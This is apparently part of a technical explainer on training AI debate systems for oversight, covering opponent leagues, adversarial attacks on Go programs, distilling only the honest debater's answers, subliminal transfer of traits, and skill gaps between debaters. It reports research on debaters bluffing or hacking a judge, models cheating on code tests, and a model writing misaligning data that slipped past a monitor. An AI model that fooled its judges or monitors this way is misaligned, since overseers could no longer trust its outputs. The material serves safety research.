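Another response is to train the judge along with the debaters. In 2022, an alignment researcher proposed an "oversight league", in which an AI agent and the evaluator that scores it are trained against each other so that both improve. The researcher assumed that a sufficiently capable agent can fool any fixed evaluator, and that even a brief lead for the agent could be disastrous. The evaluator therefore gets extra help, including human examples of good behaviour, tricks from earlier in training, and simulations of what the agent might do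 several updates ahead.

The proposal also assumes that a single scale can rank agents and evaluators by ability, so that the evaluator can stay safely ahead. One objection was that a very weak evaluator, which nearly every other agent can fool, might reject one particular agent because it recognises that agent's source code, even though the same agent fools the strongest evaluator. The ranking is then circular, as it was with the bluffer and the checker, and staying ahead has no clear meaning.

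Another objection was that many standards of good behaviour could fit the same human examples, so the evaluator might not learn the intended one. The proposal's author expected the agent to keep supplying harder examples of bad behaviour, which should narrow the possibilities, but was not sure this would be enough.

In debate, correct verdicts to train the judge on are hard to find. If the judge learned from its own decisions, any bluff that persuaded it would become a training example in favour of bluffing. Training on questions with known answers avoids this, but a judge could learn to resist bluffs about algebra and still fall for them on questions nobody can check. A changing judge would also add a third source of instability to the two changing debaters.

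### Training against the hardest past opponent

A simpler alternative to a league is to save old versions of each debater and pick opponents from them, with no exploiters. A 2026 research agenda on asymmetric debate tried this with small neural networks playing noughts and crosses. It compared three ways of training:

- With no replay, the networks playing X and O trained only against each other's current version.
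- With mean replay, the program drew four opponents at random from the current and saved versions and trained the network to raise its average score against them.
- With min replay, the program drew four in the same way, found which of them did best against the current network, and trained only against that one.

Training with no replay was unstable and performed worst. Mean replay produced mostly smooth learning curves with occasional sudden jumps and drops. Min replay performed best.

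Min replay resembles AlphaStar's rule with a high value of p. If the program has saved 20 versions, a draw of four includes the hardest about one time in five, and the whole update is then based on that version. With mean replay, it would account for only about 5% of training. But noughts and crosses is small enough for a computer to solve, and its rules determine every result. In a debate, the most successful opponent might be the one that fools the judge, so min replay could concentrate training on bluffers even more than AlphaStar's rule does.

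An experiment in the same agenda gives some idea of how much a best-responding critic helps. A proposer names the digit in a handwritten image, and a judge sees only a few of the image's 36 regions. When the proposer chose all the regions shown, its answer was right 89.8% of the time. This rose to 94.8% when the critic chose half of them after seeing the proposer's choices, and to 95.0% when they took turns. A program calculated the best move at each turn, so neither player had to learn. A league is meant to approximate such a critic through training when there are too many possible critiques to search.

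### Do debaters actually go in circles?

When Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from nearby points in one of their runs, they saw no clear cycling. This is some evidence that debates about maths don't need a league. The proposer can nearly always improve its chances by solving the problem correctly, and the word limit rules out some of the critic's tactics. Both features make cycles, in which each strategy loses to the next, less likely than in StarCraft.

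But matches between versions only 5% of the run apart might not reveal a slow cycle. Suppose a debater argues plainly for 10% of the run, bluffs for the next 10%, checks for the next 10%, and then starts again. Those matches would show either no change or the newer strategy winning. Only matches between versions 20% apart would reveal the cycle, because the later version would lose 80% of the time. The steady accuracy in these runs doesn't rule out such a cycle, because a critic can change its tactics without changing how often the proposer is right.

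A fuller test would require no extra training. With 20 saved proposers and 20 saved critics, developers could run all 400 pairings and look for late proposers that lose to old critics that earlier proposers beat. They could also report the worst win rate against any past opponent, as Vinyals and colleagues did. If late versions did well against all the old ones, training against past opponents would probably add little. Exploiters might still be useful, because this test can't reveal an attack that no saved critic has found.

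### What dedicated attackers did to Go programs

Research on Go shows how much self-play can miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing itself. Their attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for a response to any position but could not see the weights.

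The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. After Wang and colleagues blocked that attack, a new attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo plays far better than any human when it uses 4,096 steps of search per move, but the new attacker won 97% of games against it at that setting and 72% when it used ten million. Training the new attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

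Amateurs could beat the attacker, yet it beat KataGo, which is superhuman against ordinary opponents. The amateurs, KataGo and the attacker form a circle like the one in the debate example. KataGo had rarely, if ever, faced this attack in self-play.

KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of its games against a defended version using 4,096 steps of search.

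In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried a defence closer to a league. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo on games against the latest attacker (18%) and against itself (the rest), then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final defender could beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, trained after the last round of defence, won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 steps of search.

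They then trained a separate attacker from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when the defender used 4,096. The defence had therefore made attacks harder without making the program robust. Replacing KataGo's type of network did not remove the weakness either.

All nine attackers in the main sequence used some version of the ring attack, and each started training from the previous attacker's weights. AlphaStar's resets and varied exploiters are meant to prevent this sameness. Tseng and colleagues suggest training with a population of strategies as a possible remedy but did not test it, so their results show the limits of a single line of attackers, not of a full league.

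A Go program faces its attacker whenever it plays, but a proposer trained by debate is deployed without a critic, so a strange critique that beats it in training does no direct harm later. The closer counterpart to KataGo is the critic, and the closer counterpart to the attacker is a proposer that finds a kind of wrong answer the critic doesn't notice. Proposers that exploit the critic are therefore at least as important as critics that exploit the proposer, although most discussion of adversaries in debate concerns the critic.

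Beating every proposer in the league is weak evidence that a critic is reliable, since the defended KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against but still lost to new ones. A stronger test would be to reset a proposer exploiter, train it against the finished critic, and count how many of its wrong solutions get past the judge on problems with known answers.

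## Does distilling only the honest side's transcripts leave the adversary behind?

In every design so far, the model that developers deploy has taken part in debate training. Honest-side distillation instead deploys a fresh model trained only to imitate the proposer's accepted answers. Kenton and colleagues report no such experiment, and the closest studies of distillation don't involve debate. Those studies suggest that a fresh model can fail to learn an ability its teacher has but never displays, but can also pick up a teacher's habits from text that looks harmless.

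### Why train a fresh model?

The procedure could work like this:

1. Train the debaters by any method, such as self-play or a league.
2. Ask the proposer a new set of questions and run a debate about each answer.
3. Keep the answers that the judge accepts, and throw away the critiques, the rebuttals and the proposer's private reasoning.
4. Pair each answer with the bare question, leaving out the debate instructions, and train a fresh model (the student) to reproduce it.
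5. Deploy the student and delete the debaters.

In step 4, the student's loss on an answer is

−Σ log π(next token | question, answer so far)

which falls as the student gives a higher probability to each token of the answer. No judge scores the student, so it gains nothing from inventing a new trick, although it can still copy old ones.

Deleting a critic that has its own weights removes less than distilling only the honest side's transcripts, because the proposer keeps everything it learned from the judge's mistakes. If the proposer has learned to write approving remarks in the judge's voice, it will keep doing so. With distillation, a developer can remove answers containing such remarks before training the student.

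An option that takes less compute is to keep training the debater itself on the selected answers. That makes good answers more likely, but it may only hide what the debater learned as a critic. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show how hiding a capability differs from removing it. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to match the same predictions.

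When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned these models on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, using multiplication and division in place of Korean. In both cases, training had changed the original model's outputs without erasing the underlying ability from its weights.

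### What distillation has removed

Developers don't normally have a clean model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues also tried a more practical version. They used existing unlearning methods to suppress an ability in a model, then distilled that model into a student with random weights. The suppressed models relearned Korean or multiplication within a few steps of fine-tuning. The students distilled from them took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen the material.

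How well the student resisted relearning depended on how well the suppression had worked on its teacher. After one method, the teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and it solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was supposed to keep solving. Its student resisted relearning less well than the student of a teacher that solved 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems and 80% of the addition and subtraction problems.

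Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(suppressed) + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. Higher values of α made the ability harder to recover but required more training to repair the rest. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

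Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. With α at 0.25, the model relearned the material more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. They think the score was lower because they repaired the model with very little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data.

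This is good evidence that new weights matter, but the student in that case starts with no Korean and learns none from its teacher's output. A student trained on a debater's answers would probably start with some of a critic's skills. Developers would almost certainly use a pretrained model, because a few hundred thousand maths answers would not teach a random network to do much else, and a pretrained model can already write a misleading argument. The most they can hope for is that distillation doesn't make it more inclined to mislead.

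### How many of the kept answers are right?

Without reference answers, "honest" can only mean "accepted by the judge". Let p be the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of kept answers that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that 70% of answers are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the developer keeps 63,000 correct and 12,000 wrong ones. Selection has cut the error rate from 30% to 16%, but the student still trains on 12,000 wrong answers that were convincing enough for the judge to accept.

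How much selection helps depends on the ratio of a, the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers, to b, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. As the proposer learns to hack the judge, this ratio moves towards 1. Suppose that late in training the proposer's accuracy has fallen to 60%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to just 63%. The judge now accepts 91% of all answers, up from 75%, so a developer watching the acceptance rate would think the data had improved.

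A critic that fools the judge causes a different problem by leaving the developer with little data. If the judge accepts 15% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones, the ratio is 5 and 92% of the kept answers are correct, but the developer keeps only 11% of all answers. They may also be unrepresentative, made up of answers to easy questions and answers written to pre-empt false accusations.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer accuracy | Accuracy of kept data |
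|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 90% | 40% | 70% | 84% |
| Fooled by the proposer | 95% | 85% | 60% | 63% |
| Made too harsh by the critic | 15% | 3% | 70% | 92% |

A solution with a correct final answer can still be dishonest elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues point out that a model can reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. A student that imitates such a solution learns the flawed reasoning too.

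### What audits and a second judge would buy

Kenton and colleagues expect people to audit the results of debate training instead of judging each output. If experts checked 400 of the 75,000 kept answers in the first example, they would find about 64 wrong ones and could estimate the data's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. That would warn them of a hacked judge, but removing 64 of the 12,000 wrong answers would make almost no difference to the student.

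The audit becomes more useful if the wrong answers have something in common. Suppose half of them contain remarks in the judge's voice and no correct answer does. A text search could then remove 6,000 wrong answers, raising accuracy from 84% to 91%. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, nearly every solution eventually contained such remarks, so a search at that point would have removed the correct solutions too. It is better to collect the answers before a trick spreads that far.

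A second judge could check every answer. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 56,700 correct and 4,800 wrong answers pass both, and accuracy rises to 92%. Independence is unlikely, though, because two language models may accept the same wrong answers. If the second judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, accuracy rises only to about 86%, and the developer still loses a tenth of the correct answers.

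Using a second judge that played no part in training would probably help. Over thousands of updates, training has rewarded the proposer for exploiting the first judge's weaknesses, and some of those will be specific to that judge.

### Can correct answers carry a bad habit?

Even if every kept answer were correct, the student might still inherit something from the debaters. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

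1. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers.
3. They trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves.

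Nief and colleagues regard the effect as fragile. When they trained the student with one system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and tested it without any, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on the size of the student's adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that, in a much smaller model, the preference also passed to students whose weights were all trainable, so a developer can't rely on training all the weights to prevent the effect.

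The experiment closest to honest-side distillation is in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026). Teacher models that loved a particular animal wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The researchers removed every solution that had a wrong answer or mentioned the animal, then trained a copy of the same base model on the rest. In Gemma-3-4B, the probability of naming the animal rose by 13.3 percentage points on average, while training on an ordinary teacher's solutions didn't change it. The average rise across five models was 3.3 points, and in two of them the change was too small to distinguish from noise. Even a perfect check for correct answers doesn't reliably stop a trait from passing to the new model.

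Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, studied traits more like inventing quotations than liking wolves. They trained teachers to behave badly at one kind of task, such as giving medical advice or writing critiques, and then had them teach students on harmless prompts. The students also became misaligned, most strongly on the kind of task the teacher had been trained to do badly. Changing the training prompts affected how much misalignment the students picked up, but the teacher determined which tasks it appeared on. If the same holds for debate, a student trained only on good maths solutions could still make false accusations when asked to review an essay, so developers would need to test it on reviewing as well as on the questions it learned from.

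### When the reasoning gives the habit away

Some of the transfer may not be hidden. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged GPT-4o-mini to cheat on programming problems by writing code that treated the test cases specially. They kept only the 146 solutions that didn't cheat, checking many by hand, and trained models on them with the encouraging prompt removed. GPT-4o cheated more often after this training. GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, cheated less, but every model cheated more than it did when trained with the original prompt left in.

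The kept examples included the teacher model's reasoning. In half of them the teacher mentioned the test cases, and in about a third it stated an intention to pass the tests. The students were learning to think about cheating from examples in which the teacher had considered it and then written honest code.

Honest-side distillation has the same structure, because the proposer writes its answers under instructions to win a debate and the student learns them without those instructions. The proposer might reason privately about what the judge is likely to accept, which is a good reason to leave its reasoning out of the student's training data. One commenter predicted that most of the effect would disappear if students saw only the final answers, and the researchers agreed that this was worth testing. However, a student may not learn to solve a hard problem from a finished solution alone. The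 developer could ask a model that has never debated to write new reasoning for each answer.

Screening the text for signs of misconduct can miss data that would misalign the student. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small model while getting past a monitor. With enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The study shows that such data exists, but it is a harsher test than debate would normally provide, because debaters aren't rewarded for corrupting a future student.

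### Which model should be the student?

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed between copies of the same model but not between models that started from different random weights. Their explanation was that models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so a training step that moves the student towards the teacher's outputs also moves it towards the teacher's other traits.

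Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia models, which researchers can compare closely because there are versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. They counted a transfer as clear when a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The results for number lists were:

| What teacher and student had in common | Students with clear transfer | Median rise in preference among those students |
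|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but sharing one makes a very large difference. The models tested were small and had simple preferences, and the strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

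The gap disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes a passage, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage in picking it up. Askin and colleagues likewise found that misalignment passed more strongly through probabilities than through text. A developer who doesn't want the student to inherit the critic's traits should probably train it only on text, even though it would learn more per example from probabilities.

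Experiments with number lists may also understate the risk of traits passing between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Debates about open-ended questions would be much closer to those prompts than to number lists.

| Student | In its favour | Against it |
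|---|---|---|
| The debater itself | Cheapest, and keeps its skills | Keeps the critic's training in its weights |
| The same model from before debate | No debate updates in its weights | Most open to subliminal learning |
| A pretrained model from another family | Much weaker transfer through text | May be less capable, and has flaws of its own |
| A network with random weights | Best evidence of leaving abilities behind | Needs training on a scale close to pretraining |

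Most developers would find it easiest to use their own model from before debate training. If they do, Yanagisawa and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to penalise the student for moving away from its starting point:

loss = imitation loss + λ × divergence from the starting model

The penalty's weight, λ, stayed at full strength for the first pass through the data and then fell steadily to zero. In Gemma-3-4B, this cut the rise in the animal's probability from 13.3 points to 4.1. Across the five models, students still gained 22.2 points on the maths test, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, though the drop was larger for Llama-3-8B. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, and rewording the prompts didn't reliably prevent the transfer.

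### What the student loses

A student trained on first answers never learns to deal with objections. People often challenge a model's answer, and a proposer trained with rebuttals has at least practised responding. If the developer added the rebuttals to the student's data, the student would see thousands of examples of defending an answer and none of admitting a mistake. This is because the developer keeps only debates that the proposer won, and in those debates the proposer always defended its original answer.

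The developer also gives up the option of running a debate after deployment. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the best way to use debate to catch misbehaviour in a deployed model is to train models for debate first, then occasionally run a full debate on their outputs. The student would not have been trained to act as the critic in such a debate. Storing the debaters instead of deleting them would preserve this option without changing the student's weights.

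### Distilling the effect of criticism

A related method trains a model to benefit from critiques without rewarding either model for winning an argument. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The method keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. It then trains the strong model, without showing it the critique, to match the predictions it makes with the critique.

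On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the strong model's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On GPQA science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The science test had only 121 questions, so the gain there is less certain.

Jin and colleagues show that a model can absorb some of the benefit of criticism from a critic with no incentive to bluff. But their filter depends on knowing which revised answers are correct, and their student is the same model that wrote the original answers. Replacing the correctness check with a judge's verdict would bring back the selection problem.

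To test directly whether honest-side distillation leaves the adversary behind, experimenters could train two teachers, one as both proposer and critic with shared weights, and the other only as a proposer against a separate critic. Both teachers would solve the same problems, and the experimenters would use reference answers to match the two sets of solutions for accuracy. They would then train identical students on each set and ask them to review a mixture of sound and faulty work. If the first teacher's students rejected more of the sound work, the critic's habits would probably have passed to them through the proposer's answers.

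## What happens when one debater is stronger than the other?

A judge's verdict depends partly on which debater is right and partly on which one argues better. If the gap in skill is large enough, the better debater wins whichever side it argues, and the verdict is weak evidence of which debater is right. Self-play prevents such a gap when both debaters have the same role, but separate weights, frozen critics and leagues can allow one.

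### How the debaters become unequal

Two separate debaters may start out unequal, as when Paulus and colleagues had to use different versions of Llama as attacker and defender. Even identical copies can learn at different speeds, and a debater that falls far behind has trouble catching up. Suppose each debater learns by comparing eight of its sampled responses at a time, with only wins rewarded. A debater that wins 36% of its debates will have at least one win in 97% of these groups, while one that wins 5% will have a win in only 34% of them and can learn nothing from the rest.

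One role can also be easier to learn than the other, even when both debaters share weights. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic dominated a proposer with the same weights, presumably because exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques was easier than writing a solution that could withstand them.

### Elo ratings and the value of being right

The Elo system gives each player a rating so that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

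P(player 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

E₁ and E₂ are the players' ratings. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, a lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. A single rating per player can't represent a circle like the one between the bluffer and the checker, but it is good enough to measure a general gap in skill.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The difference between these ratings measures how much it helps a debater to defend the correct answer.

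Suppose being right is worth 200 points. Between equal debaters, the honest side wins 76% of the time. If the dishonest debater is 300 points stronger, the honest side is 100 points behind overall and wins

1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)) ≈ 36%

of debates. If the honest debater is the one with the 300-point lead, it wins 95%. Assigning sides at random doesn't cancel out the imbalance, because the average of 36% and 95% is only 65%, well below the 76% that equal debaters would achieve.

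In proposer-critic debate, an imbalance also changes how much the proposer gains by being right. With the truth still worth 200 points, the proposer wins this often:

| Stronger debater | With a correct answer | With a wrong answer | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer, by 600 points | 99% | 91% | 8 points |
| Proposer, by 300 | 95% | 64% | 31 points |
| Neither | 76% | 24% | 52 points |
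| Critic, by 300 | 36% | 5% | 31 points |
| Critic, by 600 | 9% | 1% | 8 points |

The reward for being right shrinks whichever debater is stronger. An advantage of 8 percentage points is less than one of the eight votes that Kenton and colleagues took from the judge, so noise would often hide it. However, a proposer that is too strong leads the judge to accept wrong answers, while a critic that is too strong leads it to reject correct ones.

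### Matches between unequal debaters

In its 2023 experiments, Anthropic varied the debaters' strength by using versions from different stages of training and by selecting the most convincing of several arguments. The gap between the honest and dishonest debaters' ratings "quite seriously impacted" the judge's accuracy.

Anthropic trained the judge on questions with known answers, using the debaters' arguments as input. After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy depended notably less on the gap in strength between the debaters. When the debaters were equally strong, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had probably become better at evaluating arguments.

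The tournament by Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters, built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. Some picked the best of several arguments and others revised their arguments after criticism. No debater played a copy of itself. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters.

Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when each debated a copy of itself. Anthropic had earlier seen no strong effect from improving both debaters together. Both results are compatible with a gap in skill being harmful, because making both debaters better may help the judge even though making only the dishonest one better would hurt.

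Two features of the tournament may have made arguing for the correct answer look like a bigger advantage than it would be after debate training. Debaters could show the judge verified quotations, and judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed these. The models also tended to concede when defending a wrong answer, though Khan and colleagues made this less common by choosing plausible wrong answers. Debate training penalizes conceding, so a 200-point advantage at the start of training might be much smaller by the end.

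Copies of a model can also perform unequally in a particular debate. Human judges in the same study chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, and in 26% it had failed to respond adequately to its opponent.

Ratings also depend on the judge. When language models judged, Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 when it chose the best of four arguments, and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60 when it chose the best of sixteen. The formula gives Claude a 69% chance of winning. But when people judged debates between copies of the same model, their accuracy was very similar for the two models. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models find different things persuasive. A developer should therefore measure the gap between debaters using the judge that will supply the rewards.

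These models are several generations old, so the exact effect sizes are mainly of historical interest. Newer work often varies the judge instead. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and compares judges of different strengths. Among these studies, Anthropic's early experiment still measures most directly what happens when the debaters are unequal.

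### A gap between judge and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also used Elo ratings, but to measure the gap between an overseer and the system it oversees. In their debates, the judge oversees the debaters. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points stronger than its overseer in general ability, as measured by people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The estimates allow for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next.

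| Task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other tasks is misleading, because a judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time, while guessing almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance. The figures are also extrapolated from experiments in which the models differed by at most 274 points.

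Engels and colleagues found that as models became more capable, they judged better on most question sets, but their success as debaters against a given judge stayed about the same. They consider this promising for oversight. But when both debaters improve together, their gains can cancel out, so the result doesn't show that a judge could resist a dishonest debater that had improved while its opponent had not.

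### When the critic is no better than the judge

A critic as strong as the proposer can still be useless if it can't tell the judge anything new. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. It scores judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows the share of correct debate verdicts for which the judge had checked the work itself.

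| Debaters and judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

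The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero.

In every pairing, the debater solved more problems than the judge and was better at checking answers than at producing them, but neither difference predicted whether debate would help. Debate helped when the critic classified answers as right or wrong more accurately than the judge did from reading the answer alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge.

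The judges in those two pairings also stopped checking. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts, but in debates it mostly summarised each side's arguments. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so five pairings aren't enough to tell which one matters more.

Elasky and colleagues later added maths problems and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight pairings. For gpt-oss on maths, though, debate did better than consultancy but no better than showing the judge the solution without further argument. The judge scored 0.682 with consultancy, 0.746 with debate and 0.750 with the solution alone, so debate only undid the harm caused by the proposer's one-sided defence.

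The critic in Elasky and colleagues' method could also agree with the proposer, so its opinion was useful evidence, and judges relied on it heavily. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate objected that the method was closer to an assisted grader, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

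A critic trained to win objects to nearly everything, so the judge can learn only from the content of its critiques, not from the fact that it objects. To help the judge, such a critic therefore probably has to be a better classifier than the judge, and even that may not be enough.

### Small critics and old critics

A small frozen critic takes little compute to run, but if it classifies answers no better than the judge, its critiques may sound confident without helping the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for this before training. Developers would give the critic and the judge the same solutions to problems with known answers, ask each whether the solutions are correct, and compare their scores.

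Developers should repeat the test on the proposer's latest solutions, because a good score on old ones can mislead. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a related problem in training without debate, where a generator writes reasoning and a critic tries to distinguish it from genuine examples. A critic smaller than the generator scored well on held-out examples, but within a few hundred steps it was relying on shortcuts and gave the generator nothing to learn from. The TraceForge developers then made the critic at least as large as the generator.

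A frozen critic becomes less effective as the proposer improves, even if the critic was large enough at the start. In the Elo example, if the two start out equal and the proposer then gains 300 points on the critic, the share of the proposer's wrong answers that win rises from 24% to 64%.

### Ways to restore the balance

If the debaters have separate weights, a developer can give the weaker one a higher learning rate or more updates, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for the estimator.

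It is hard to tell when the debaters are evenly matched. A proposer that is usually right should win more often than an equally skilled critic, so an even split of wins is the wrong target. Suppose the proposer is right 90% of the time, and arguing for the correct answer gives a debater a 200-point Elo advantage. With equally skilled debaters, the proposer would win 71% of debates. To lower that to 50%, the developer would have to make the critic about 170 points stronger, and the proposer would then win only 54% of the debates in which its answer is correct, instead of 76%.

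A better target is for correct answers to win as often as wrong answers lose. This requires some questions with known answers, as does choosing critics for a league by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A balance reached on those questions may not hold on harder ones.

Another option is to stop training the stronger side early. *TraceForge* ends the critic's initial training once the critic gives the genuine example a probability at least 0.2 higher than the generated one. A debate critic could likewise stop training once it separates correct from incorrect answers well enough, and resume when the proposer catches up.

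Handicaps are easier to adjust. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, Claude 2.1 gained 79 points from choosing the best of four arguments, so extra samples could close a modest gap. Word limits also work, since GPT-4-Turbo as judge gave higher ratings to debaters with longer arguments. But a handicap can even out the wins without giving the weaker debater the knowledge it lacks. A critic that hasn't noticed a flaw won't expose it by writing another hundred words. Extra samples may not help much either, since Arcadia Alignment gained little by selecting the critic's best attempts.

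Resetting both debaters to a common starting point removes the gap in strength, but it also erases what they have learned. The developer could instead copy one debater's weights to the other. Copying the critic's weights to the proposer would bring the effects of adversarial training into the proposer, which separating the models was meant to prevent, so the developer should copy the proposer's weights to the critic. The critic would gain everything the proposer had learned about the problems, but it would have to relearn how to criticise.

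If the models must be unequal, the proposer will often be stronger, because it is the model the developer wants to deploy. But the Elo table gives a reason to prefer a stronger critic. A correct answer is about seven times as likely to win as a wrong one when the critic is 300 points stronger, but only one and a half times as likely when the proposer is 300 points stronger. This holds only if the critic's extra skill doesn't reduce the advantage of being right. A critic that is stronger because it bluffs better could defeat correct and incorrect answers equally often, in which case the judge could learn nothing from its wins.

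### Giving the honest side an advantage

When the developer knows the correct answers, it can give the honest side the stronger model, which could help to train a judge. Early debates would contain clear explanations of the truth and fairly obvious lies, and the developer could strengthen the dishonest side as the judge improved. Giving the honest side an advantage also makes sense when the truth takes longer to explain than the lie, as with a subtle error in a long proof. Allowing that side extra words may then only offset a disadvantage it already had.

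On questions without known answers, nobody knows which side should get the stronger model. A developer who tests debate only with the stronger model on the honest side may also overestimate how well it works. In the Elo example, the judge is right 95% of the time when the honest debater has a 300-point lead, but only 36% of the time when the dishonest debater has the same lead.

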